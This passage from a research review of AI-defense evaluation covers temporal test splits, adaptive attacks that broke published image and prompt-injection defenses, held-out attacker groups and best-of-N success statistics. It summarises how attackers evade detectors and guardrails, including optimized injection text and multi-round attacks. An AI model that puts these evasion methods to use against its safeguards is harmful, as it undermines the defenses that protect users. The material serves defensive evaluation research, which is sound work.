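| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 63.9 | 98.1 |

Each update dealt with its own threat, and later versions kept that improvement. But the updates did little to prepare the guardrail for the next threat. When a new threat appeared, the version in use scored on average only 5.6 points higher than the original version would have. A company that reported only the last column would be reporting how well it fixes known failures.

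The scores in the third column are probably lower than they would be for a typical new threat. An update began only after the guardrail had failed, so threats that it handled well never entered the study. Some of the failures were false alarms. On role-play prompts, the original version caught 97.4% of harmful requests but flagged 66.9% of benign ones. The scores in the last column may be somewhat too high, because Sangfor's system releases a version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat, apparently on the same test data.

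Whether a defense detects a threat can matter more than how fast it retrains. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 on misinformation about territory. Those prompts read like ordinary text, so it never updated itself.

### Which date counts

A temporal split depends on the date attached to each attack, and an attack can have several dates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three for Android apps: when someone created the app, when it appeared in a store, and when an outside archive first recorded it. Creation dates are easy to fake, and Android's development tools have removed them by default since 2016. Even an accurate creation date can mislead, because attackers republish old malware.

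Chow and colleagues rebuilt a well-known collection of apps created from 2014 to 2018. They drew three versions from the apps an archive held in 2019 and three from those it held in 2025. Among apps created in 2017 and 2018, the 2025 versions had more malware from familiar families. The archive had kept adding apps with old creation dates, so the same selection rule produced a different and probably easier test.

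Chow and colleagues recommend dating apps by when a store published them. In their data, archive dates were a poor substitute. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, records when it first receives an app, and for malware from 2023 those dates matched the store's dates no better than random dates did. Pendlebury and colleagues had earlier found no such problem when they compared creation dates with VirusTotal's dates for 25,000 older apps, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the period and on which dates are compared.

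A jailbreak has a date when someone wrote it, another when someone posted it and another when it first reached a company's product. The relevant date for training data is when the company could have had the labeled example, while for test data it is when the attack arrived. An old jailbreak that someone reuses in June belongs in the June test, even if the detector trained on it in January.

**Labels can arrive late.** Antivirus programs sometimes change their verdict on an app, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts settle after about a year. They ended their collection in 2016 so that its labels would be reliable. This makes the test more accurate, but it also gives the simulated detector better training labels than a real one would have had. A stricter simulation of a developer training on 1 January 2015 would use only the verdicts available that day.

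**Older defenses affect which attacks get recorded.** Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it, and as malware if at least four did. They left out the doubtful cases in between. Malware that every program missed therefore counts as harmless. Piet and colleagues searched their benign queries for hidden jailbreaks. They sent the queries to a language model, read the 1,200 whose answers a moderation tool had flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any that failed against that model would have stayed among the benign queries.

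### Models that are newer than the test

Date order is harder to enforce when a detector starts from a pretrained model. *Moirae* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents run an Android app and judge its behavior, without training on labeled apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. A conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. *MARD* (2026) reports similar stability for another agent system over the same years. (It puts the same conventional detector's accuracy in 2021 at 71.4%, so the size of the gap depends on the sample of apps.)

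These agents may have an advantage because they reason about what an app does, which changes more slowly than its code. But the models behind systems published in 2026 were probably trained on text written after 2021, including reports about the malware in the test, while the conventional detector's training data ended in 2016. The comparison shows that the agents work on old malware, but not how well they will work on malware newer than their models.

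*JailbreaksOverTime* has the same weakness. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026), the standard prompt format for Llama-3.2-3B gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, which is also when the benchmark ends. The detector trained on the first month may therefore have started from a model that had already read scripts from the later months. If so, a detector actually built in early 2023 might have declined faster. Testing only on attacks from after the base model's training, as Liu did with AgentDojo, would remove this doubt but leave less data.

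### When only the date in the prompt changes

Many models receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt, so rerunning an old test can give a different result even if the model and the attacks are the same. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they reran the jailbreaks with the same date, all 786 produced identical answers. On each of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks failed. More than half failed on at least one of these dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

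The team had kept only jailbreaks that worked on one date, including some that barely worked. Others that failed on that date might succeed on another, so the result doesn't mean that a different date makes the model 15% to 32% safer. The finding is mainly a warning that stored collections of successful attacks will tend to look weaker whenever someone reruns them under new conditions.

The date in the prompt can affect detectors too. Zahran and colleagues trained probes on the same model's activations and set their thresholds with one date in the prompt. On average across the model's later layers, the probes missed 2.4% of harmful prompts, but they missed 3.7% to 4.4% on the plausible dates that changed the model's output most. None of the 11 evaluation packages the team examined fixes the date by default. A developer comparing attacks from different months should set the same date for every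 run and record it. Otherwise, the results will mix the effect of the date with changes in the attacks.

### What the attackers had seen

Attacks in a temporal holdout show some adaptation to defenses. JailbreakChat users voted for scripts that worked on the chatbots available at the time, and looked for new ones as developers blocked the old ones. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. Attacks thus reflect the defenses that existed when people wrote them. Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones shows whether a detector can keep up with attackers who are responding to those defenses.

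A test split by time still can't include attackers' responses to the detector being tested. If a company tests a new detector on attacks from January to June, attackers chose those prompts to get past its old detector, and more months of data wouldn't change that. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as a worst case of drift and set them aside as a separate problem.

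Records from a defense in use are more likely to include attacks adapted to it. Some of the threats in Ming and colleagues' study appeared in traffic that the current version of Sangfor's guardrail was screening, so some of the attackers may have been reacting to it. But Sangfor's team also collects new jailbreak techniques from research papers, internet forums and its own testers, and those may not have been aimed at its guardrail.

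### Several cut-offs, and new families

An arbitrary cut-off date between training and test data may happen to suit a detector, which Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". On *AndroTruth* (2025), a malware dataset built from expert reports, for example, one model that assigns malware to families had an F1 score, averaged over families, of 42.6% with a 2020 cut-off and 62.1% with a 2022 cut-off. Later cut-offs leave more data for training, so the rise doesn't mean that the malware became easier to classify.

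In a rolling evaluation, the company repeatedly moves the cut-off forward and reruns the test. For example, it trains on months one to six and tests on month seven, then trains on months one to seven and tests on month eight. The scores estimate how well a detector will do next month if the company retrains it every month. A single cut-off followed by a long test instead estimates how long the company can go without retraining the detector. As in leave-one-family-out testing, the scores aren't independent, but their spread gives some idea of how much one month can differ from another.

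A rolling evaluation should retrain the detector only as often as the company will in practice, using only the labels the company would have at each retraining. Otherwise it measures a better-maintained detector than the one in use.

Time also doesn't separate families. After any cut-off, some attacks belong to families from the training data and others to new ones. If v is the share from known families, the overall miss rate is

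miss rate = v × (miss rate on known families) + (1 − v) × (miss rate on new families)

Suppose the detector misses 5% of later attacks from known families and 60% of attacks from new ones. If 80% of the attacks come from known families, it misses 16% overall. If that share falls to 50%, the detector misses 32.5% overall, even though it is no worse at detecting either kind. The company can tell these situations apart only if it reports the two miss rates separately, along with v.

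A time-and-family split tests only on families that first appeared after the cut-off, and would give the 60%. It is stricter than leaving out one family at a time regardless of date, because if the company withholds an old family, the training data may still contain later attacks based on it. However, few families may be new in any given period, and the test leaves out returning attacks, which could be most of the attacks the detector has to handle.

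Attacks within a known family also change. *AndroTruth* kept the same families on both sides of each cut-off, and both models tested still did much worse than in a random five-fold evaluation. How quickly new families arrive can still determine how a detector appears to age. Chow and colleagues compared two malware collections from the same years that both followed TESSERACT's constraints. New families steadily replaced old ones in the first collection, while the second showed no clear trend. All five detectors they tested scored higher on the second.

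## What happened when published defenses met adaptive attacks

Since 2017, several teams have run adaptive attacks against published defenses that had done well in their original tests. Most of the defenses did much worse against these attacks.

### Ten detectors of altered images

The early studies were about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find the change by following gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Researchers had struggled to build classifiers that label such images correctly, so some tried to build detectors to reject them.

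Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector trains the classifier to put altered images in an extra class. After Carlini and Wagner retrained it on images altered by a strong attack, it caught 98.5% of new altered images, which were made to fool only the original classifier. An ordinary held-out test would have measured only this result. When they aimed the same attack at the classifier and detector together, the attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the change grew by only 10%.

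Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner targeted each one, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner count all ten as defeated in their summary, but in the text they call one "not completely broken". That detector reruns the classifier with random parts switched off and checks whether the answers agree. On small color photographs, evading it took changes about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

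The original papers had shown that the detectors recognized existing attacks, but not that an attacker couldn't avoid whatever the detectors looked for. For example, one detector worked on a dataset of handwritten digits because the border pixels are nearly always blank and the usual attacks change them. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged.

### Defenses that only blocked the search

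Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradients missing, random or useless, so the usual search for an adversarial example stalled even though such examples still existed.

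The team got around this by approximating the missing gradients or averaging over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven defenses completely, reducing accuracy on attacked images to between 0% and 9%, measured without the extra training that some of these defenses add. They partially defeated the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. The developers of one defense had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but the team ran one and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

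The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from generated attacks. The team could not push either defense below its claimed accuracy, but the claims were modest. The better defense, which generates new attacks on the classifier throughout training, labeled 47% of attacked images correctly.

Adding a defense to adversarial training could even make a model less robust. One paper combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The classifier had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

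In these evaluations, researchers wrongly concluded that no adversarial examples existed because their attacks found none. Athalye and colleagues list checks for this mistake. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, and an attacker without access to the gradients shouldn't do better than one who has them. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, researchers need to improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the defense.

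### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the results reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, reducing accuracy well below the published figures. They picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they did not drop any after seeing the results. The creators of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the creators of the other did not reply.

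The papers' own adaptive attacks were often not properly adapted to the defenses they tested. Many papers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one. Others searched for inputs that met some goal other than fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search could have failed to fool it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the original papers' attacks. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

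An earlier set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), had explained why reusing attacks is risky. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against older defenses, so those attacks may well fail against a new defense that is no stronger than the older ones.

### Attempts at a standard test

Results are hard to compare when each evaluation depends on the attacker's skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients and one does not, so a defense that only makes gradients unhelpful should still fail.

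Running several attacks also allows a stricter way of scoring, which Athalye and colleagues had recommended. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. One could report the classifier's accuracy under the single most damaging attack:

min over a of [ average over x of c(a, x) ]

The stricter score counts an image as safe only if it withstands every attack:

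average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ]

Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The first formula gives 50% and the second gives 0%. An attacker can choose a different method for each image, so the second formula is closer to what the defender faces.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version of the attack that takes slightly more computation. For 13 classifiers, accuracy fell by more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

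*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that covers more than 120 classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it shows each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack. Readers can compare defenses under the same attack and see whether a different attack has lowered a defense's accuracy further. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but noted that it has no undefended classifiers to show how much a defense reduces ordinary accuracy.

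A standard attack misses weaknesses specific to one defense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that assembles a different attack for each defense. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the standard AutoAttack. On the rest, it was about as strong or stronger. So researchers can automate part of the work of adapting an attack, contrary to what Tramèr and colleagues concluded.

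Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, explains why one would be hard to build. Research on images settled on a narrow problem, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave a wrong label. A jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Gradients are also less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, and people still find worse failures than programs do.

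### Twenty tests of language-model defenses

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using two agents built on small open models. With no defense, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases against one agent and 9% against the other. Defenses reduced these rates, one of them from 56% to 12%. The team then added text to each injection, using an optimization program to tune that text to the agent and its defense. The attack success rate rose above 50% for every combination of agent and defense tested.

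Protect AI's detector, which had scored well on obfuscated prompts in Akhi's study, flagged 61% of the original injections, but 1% of the tuned ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. The attackers had full access to the agent and the detector. Their success rate against the second agent rose from 9% to over 50%, so the tuned text must have overcome the agent's own resistance as well as the defenses.

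In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions released a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. They argue that language-model researchers had forgotten the lessons of the image studies. Researchers had tested most new defenses only against fixed collections of known attacks, or against general-purpose search programs with little computing power. The team tested twelve defenses, choosing an attack they thought likely to work against each one. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its failed attempts. In others, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The team also recruited people to attack by hand.

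| Approach | Defense | Success rate of automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | about 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | about 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

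The attack success rate was about 90% or higher for ten of the twelve defenses, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B with extra training to ignore planted instructions, resisted fixed attacks far better than adaptive ones. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues used a smaller selection of AgentDojo tasks, on which fixed attacks succeeded 5% of the time and their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. For ordinary Llama-3.3, the rates were 35% and 100%, so the extra training stopped most of the fixed attacks but hardly any of the adaptive ones. The attacker did need more tries against MetaSecAlign, with a median of 37 per successful search instead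 of 14.

Results also depended on the model behind the defense. The next table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for Gemini-2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defense | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
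| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer relying on the fixed attack would have had no failures to investigate. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its resistance would remain if its owners tuned it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

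More than 500 people took part in the team's attack competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the people because it pools all their attempts but counts only one run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

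### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model has a task, such as keeping a password secret or assessing a scientific paper fairly. The attacker, another language model, gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three models played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

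| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The table uses figures from the full paper by Jain and colleagues, whose conference abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. Success was still rising when the contests ended, so a longer limit would probably have produced higher rates.

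Some of this rise could come from having more tries. To check, the team ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts either way. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. In these scenarios, learning from the defender mattered far more than repeated tries.

Claude Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that did not show in the averages. In a repeat with 60 contests per defender, Opus gave away the password in 30 and Gemini in three. In the paper-assessment scenario, where the attacker invents an authority for changing the paper's score, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none.

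### Why a fixed list can't replace the attacker

Grouping attacks by family, holding out datasets and splitting by date all divide known attacks between training and testing. None of them can add an attack that someone will devise only after seeing the defense. Even attacks saved from an adaptive test may not suit a different target.

To test how well saved attacks work on other targets, Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests against all three models. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A company that tested a new model on attacks saved from other models could therefore miss most of what a live attacker would find.

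Transfer also depended on which model the attacks had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A saved list of attacks is more informative if it comes from a target that was hard to beat.

Attacks from an earlier adaptive test can also go out of date when the defense changes. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data, and say that the attacker must account for any later changes to the defense.

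### How realistic are the attackers?

Researchers in these studies often know more and have more computing power than a criminal would. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their evidence includes entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors and 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. On a poster about the paper, they say that real attackers use simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who used gradients.

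The objection is strongest where attackers get little feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, points out that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and that it isn't designed to answer their queries. It argues that costly defenses against gradient attacks therefore bring these detectors little benefit.

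But attackers can adapt without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that work best. Nasr and colleagues attacked most of the defenses they tested with a search program that used only text and scores. The people in their competition typed into a web page and weren't told which model they faced or whether it had a defense. So the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues weaken the case for gradient attacks, such as those of Zhan and colleagues, much more than the case for adaptive testing.

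Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages. The attack program received each detector's confidence score, and the human attackers could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. Someone who hides instructions in an email to a stranger would normally see neither, but anyone can download a public detector such as PIGuard and read its scores.

Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defense can be beaten at all, not how much computing power that takes. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. That standard suits a defense against well-funded attackers, but a company worried about petty fraud may reasonably care how much effort an attack takes. In this study, it often took little. The program could make up to 800 tries per case, but the median successful search took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. That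 many tries is practical for an attacker who can experiment freely, but far too many for one whose account the company closes after three alarms.

### Comparing results and interpreting failed attacks

Adaptive tests are hard to compare because each uses a different attack. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by their results, since the benchmarks and methods varied. The choice of attacker matters even when the defending model is fixed. In an open competition that Jain and colleagues organized, all entrants used the same language model with their own software around it, and attackers' success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points.

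Defenses are even harder to compare when the attackers are human. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions beat an undefended version of Gemini-2.5 Flash on one task, and 23.8% beat the version protected by PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Participants varied in skill and persistence, and some may have sent the same attack repeatedly, which could have affected these rates. To compare two defenses, a developer would have to give the same attackers the same budget and feedback against each, and let them adapt to both.

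A failed attack is also weak evidence that a defense works. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches off random parts of the classifier, it caught 60% of their images. They looked into why the attack had failed, changed what it searched for, and then succeeded 98% of the time. A team using only Nasr and colleagues' search program would have found no successful attack in about nine of the 29 cases, but human attackers beat the defense in all nine.

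Jain and colleagues' results show a similar problem. Giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds lowered attack success from 31 of 54 contests to 17. When they also tried to adapt the attacker by rewriting its instructions for a defender with memory, success fell further, to 8 of 54, though the samples are small enough for chance to explain the drop from 17 to 8. Reporting only the 8 would have made the defense look better than it was. The attack success rate in an adaptive test is best read as a minimum for what attackers with that budget and access can achieve.

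Defenders can reply that most attackers aren't experts, so a detector that stops casual attempts is worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have some practical value for this. A static test is a reasonable way to check the claim because casual attackers reuse known attacks. The AgentDojo results in the table support the claim for only some detectors. On Gemini, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26%. AgentDojo's fixed attack is a single template, so a developer would want to test against a broader, more recent set of attacks before relying on either figure.

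### Designs that have held up better

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defenses because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the cases they had selected. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, which include CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside material. Instructions planted in an email therefore arrive too late to add a step to the plan, whether or not the system recognizes them as an attack.

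However, such an agent can't do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads, like carrying out a list of tasks in a document. Nasr and colleagues say these defenses suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They recommend testing them on tasks where the agent's actions depend partly on outside material, because those are the tasks where an attacker has a chance of succeeding.

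Much simpler changes can also help against particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the number of successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. In the scenario about assessing a paper, it fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario, it stayed at 18 of 45, perhaps because revealing a secret doesn't have to contradict the original task. The attackers were live and could respond to the change, so the improvement is better evidence than a lower score on saved attacks would be. However, the test covered one attacking model and six scenarios, which the team selected after seeing earlier results.

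## Keeping the final attackers separate from those used in development

Because adaptive attacks have often broken published defenses, a developer may hire attackers before release, fix whatever they find and let them try again. Several rounds of this usually strengthen a defense, but they also fit it to those particular attackers, so their final score predicts little about how other attackers would do. As with attack texts, the remedy is to keep some attackers out of development and bring them in only at the end.

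### Two groups of attackers

Suppose the company lets group A attack its chatbot during development. At first, group A succeeds on 90 of 100 forbidden requests, as in the earlier example. After five rounds of patches, it succeeds on 10. The company then freezes the detector, its threshold, the chatbot and its instructions, and brings in group B, which took no part in development. With the same budget, group B succeeds on 55. The 10% measures how well the company has dealt with group A's methods, so the 55% is a better guide to how often skilled attackers it hasn't faced before would succeed.

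Group B may study the defense as closely as the rules allow, but the developers must not learn group B's methods, prompts or software until the test is over. The groups also have to attack differently. If both use the same search program or the same collection of jailbreaks, group B adds little to what group A already tested. With automated attackers, the company can hold out a search method for the final test. For example, it might develop the defense against a program that evolves prompt templates, then test it against human attackers and a program that uses reinforcement learning.

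A weak final attacker makes a defense look stronger than it is. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated attackers against the same models, with up to 60 tries per request. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP succeeded on 1.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests, MAGIC on 36.2%, and the team's own program, DARWIN-Attack, on 78.2%. These gaps may be overstated, because the team had more reason to tune its own program than its rivals'. Still, a company that had chosen TAP as its only final attacker would have reported a nearly perfect defense. Having several independent groups attack the defense, and reporting each group's result, lowers this risk.

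### Rules to settle before the test

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers can compare success rates only after specifying what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and under what conditions they work. The company should write this down before group B starts.

Attackers should know at least as much as a determined outsider could find out. That includes the whole program if anyone can download the detector, but may include only the answers if the target is a hosted chatbot. An attacker who sees the detector's score after each try can tell whether a change helped even if the detector still blocked the prompt, while one who sees only a refusal has to guess. A company that can afford two tests could run one with the feedback that real users get and one with full access.

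An attacker's budget includes what it carries over from earlier requests as well as its tries per request. DARWIN-Attack gets 60 tries per request, but it also stores which sequences of strategies worked on earlier requests to the same model, so it is more experienced by the end of the list than at the start. Qi and colleagues let the rival programs keep their memories too, gave every program the requests in the same order, and erased the memories when the model or the list changed. A test that erased them after every request would measure a less experienced attacker.

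Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and a judge's mistakes can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for one try per goal, where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

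Larger attack budgets make false successes more common. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 0.5% of failed tries as successes, independently each time. After 100 failed tries at each goal, it will have recorded a false success on about 39% of the goals. An attacker who uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may distort the results even more by learning to fool the judge. The final score should therefore come from a different judge than the one that guides the search, with people checking at least a sample.

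*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, rechecked every apparent success. Qi and colleagues had a second model rejudge their recorded attacks, which changed the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 78.2% to 78.5%. For attacks on detectors, they also required the disguised prompt to keep the meaning of the original request. Otherwise, turning a harmful request into a harmless one could count as a success.

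The company should also decide in advance when the test will end, because developers who can end it whenever they like may do so while the results look good. Attackers can move on after their first success on a goal, as long as they record how many tries it took.

Once the company patches a flaw that group B found, the 55% no longer describes the defense in use, and group B's attacks become development data. Group B can attack the patched version, but a low score would, like group A's 10%, describe only attackers whose earlier attacks helped shape the defense. A new estimate for unfamiliar attackers requires a group C. Because skilled attackers are scarce, the company could split group B before testing and keep half its members in reserve.

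### How success grows with the number of tries

The earlier calculation for a 2% chance per try works for any chance p. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. These figures all describe the same attacker and defense, so quoting only one can mislead.

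Researchers sometimes compare attack success rates that were measured with different numbers of answers per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published experiment on a Llama 2 model in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation got 392 answers to each request and submitted the one that looked most harmful. GCG got only one answer, so the experiment couldn't show which method was better.

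Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. They randomly sampled 50 answers per request and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though with a different judge. The 83% is probably inflated, since the team found that some requests, such as a question about using dating apps, were not harmful. Plain repetition is still a useful baseline for testing whether a new attack adds anything at the same budget.

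The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the goals have a 2% chance per try and the other half are impossible. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed on 43% of goals instead of 63%, and no number of tries can exceed 50%. For a given average, differences between goals always lower the expected success rate over multiple tries, because extra tries add little on easy goals the attacker has already achieved.

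A test by the security firm Gray Swan seems to show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of strong prompt injections for three different numbers of tries. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-try rate.

| Tries | Measured success | Equal, independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
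| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model such differences between goals. They assume that the success chance p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution gives the share of requests that survive N tries. For large N it is approximately

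surviving share ≈ c × N^(−α)

where c and α depend on the attacker, the model, the judge and the requests. If many requests have a chance close to zero, α is small and the surviving share falls slowly. A result at n tries then gives an estimate at a larger number N:

surviving share at N = (surviving share at n) × (n/N)^α

In the Opus 4.5 test, the surviving share fell from 66.4% at 10 tries to 37% at 100, which implies an α of about 0.25. If the pattern continued, the surviving share would fall to about 21% at 1,000 tries, for an attack success rate of 79%.

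Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attackers, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates p separately for each request and applies the repeated-tries formula, was off by 12 points. It estimates p as zero for any request that failed in all 100 tries, so it predicts that the request will never succeed.

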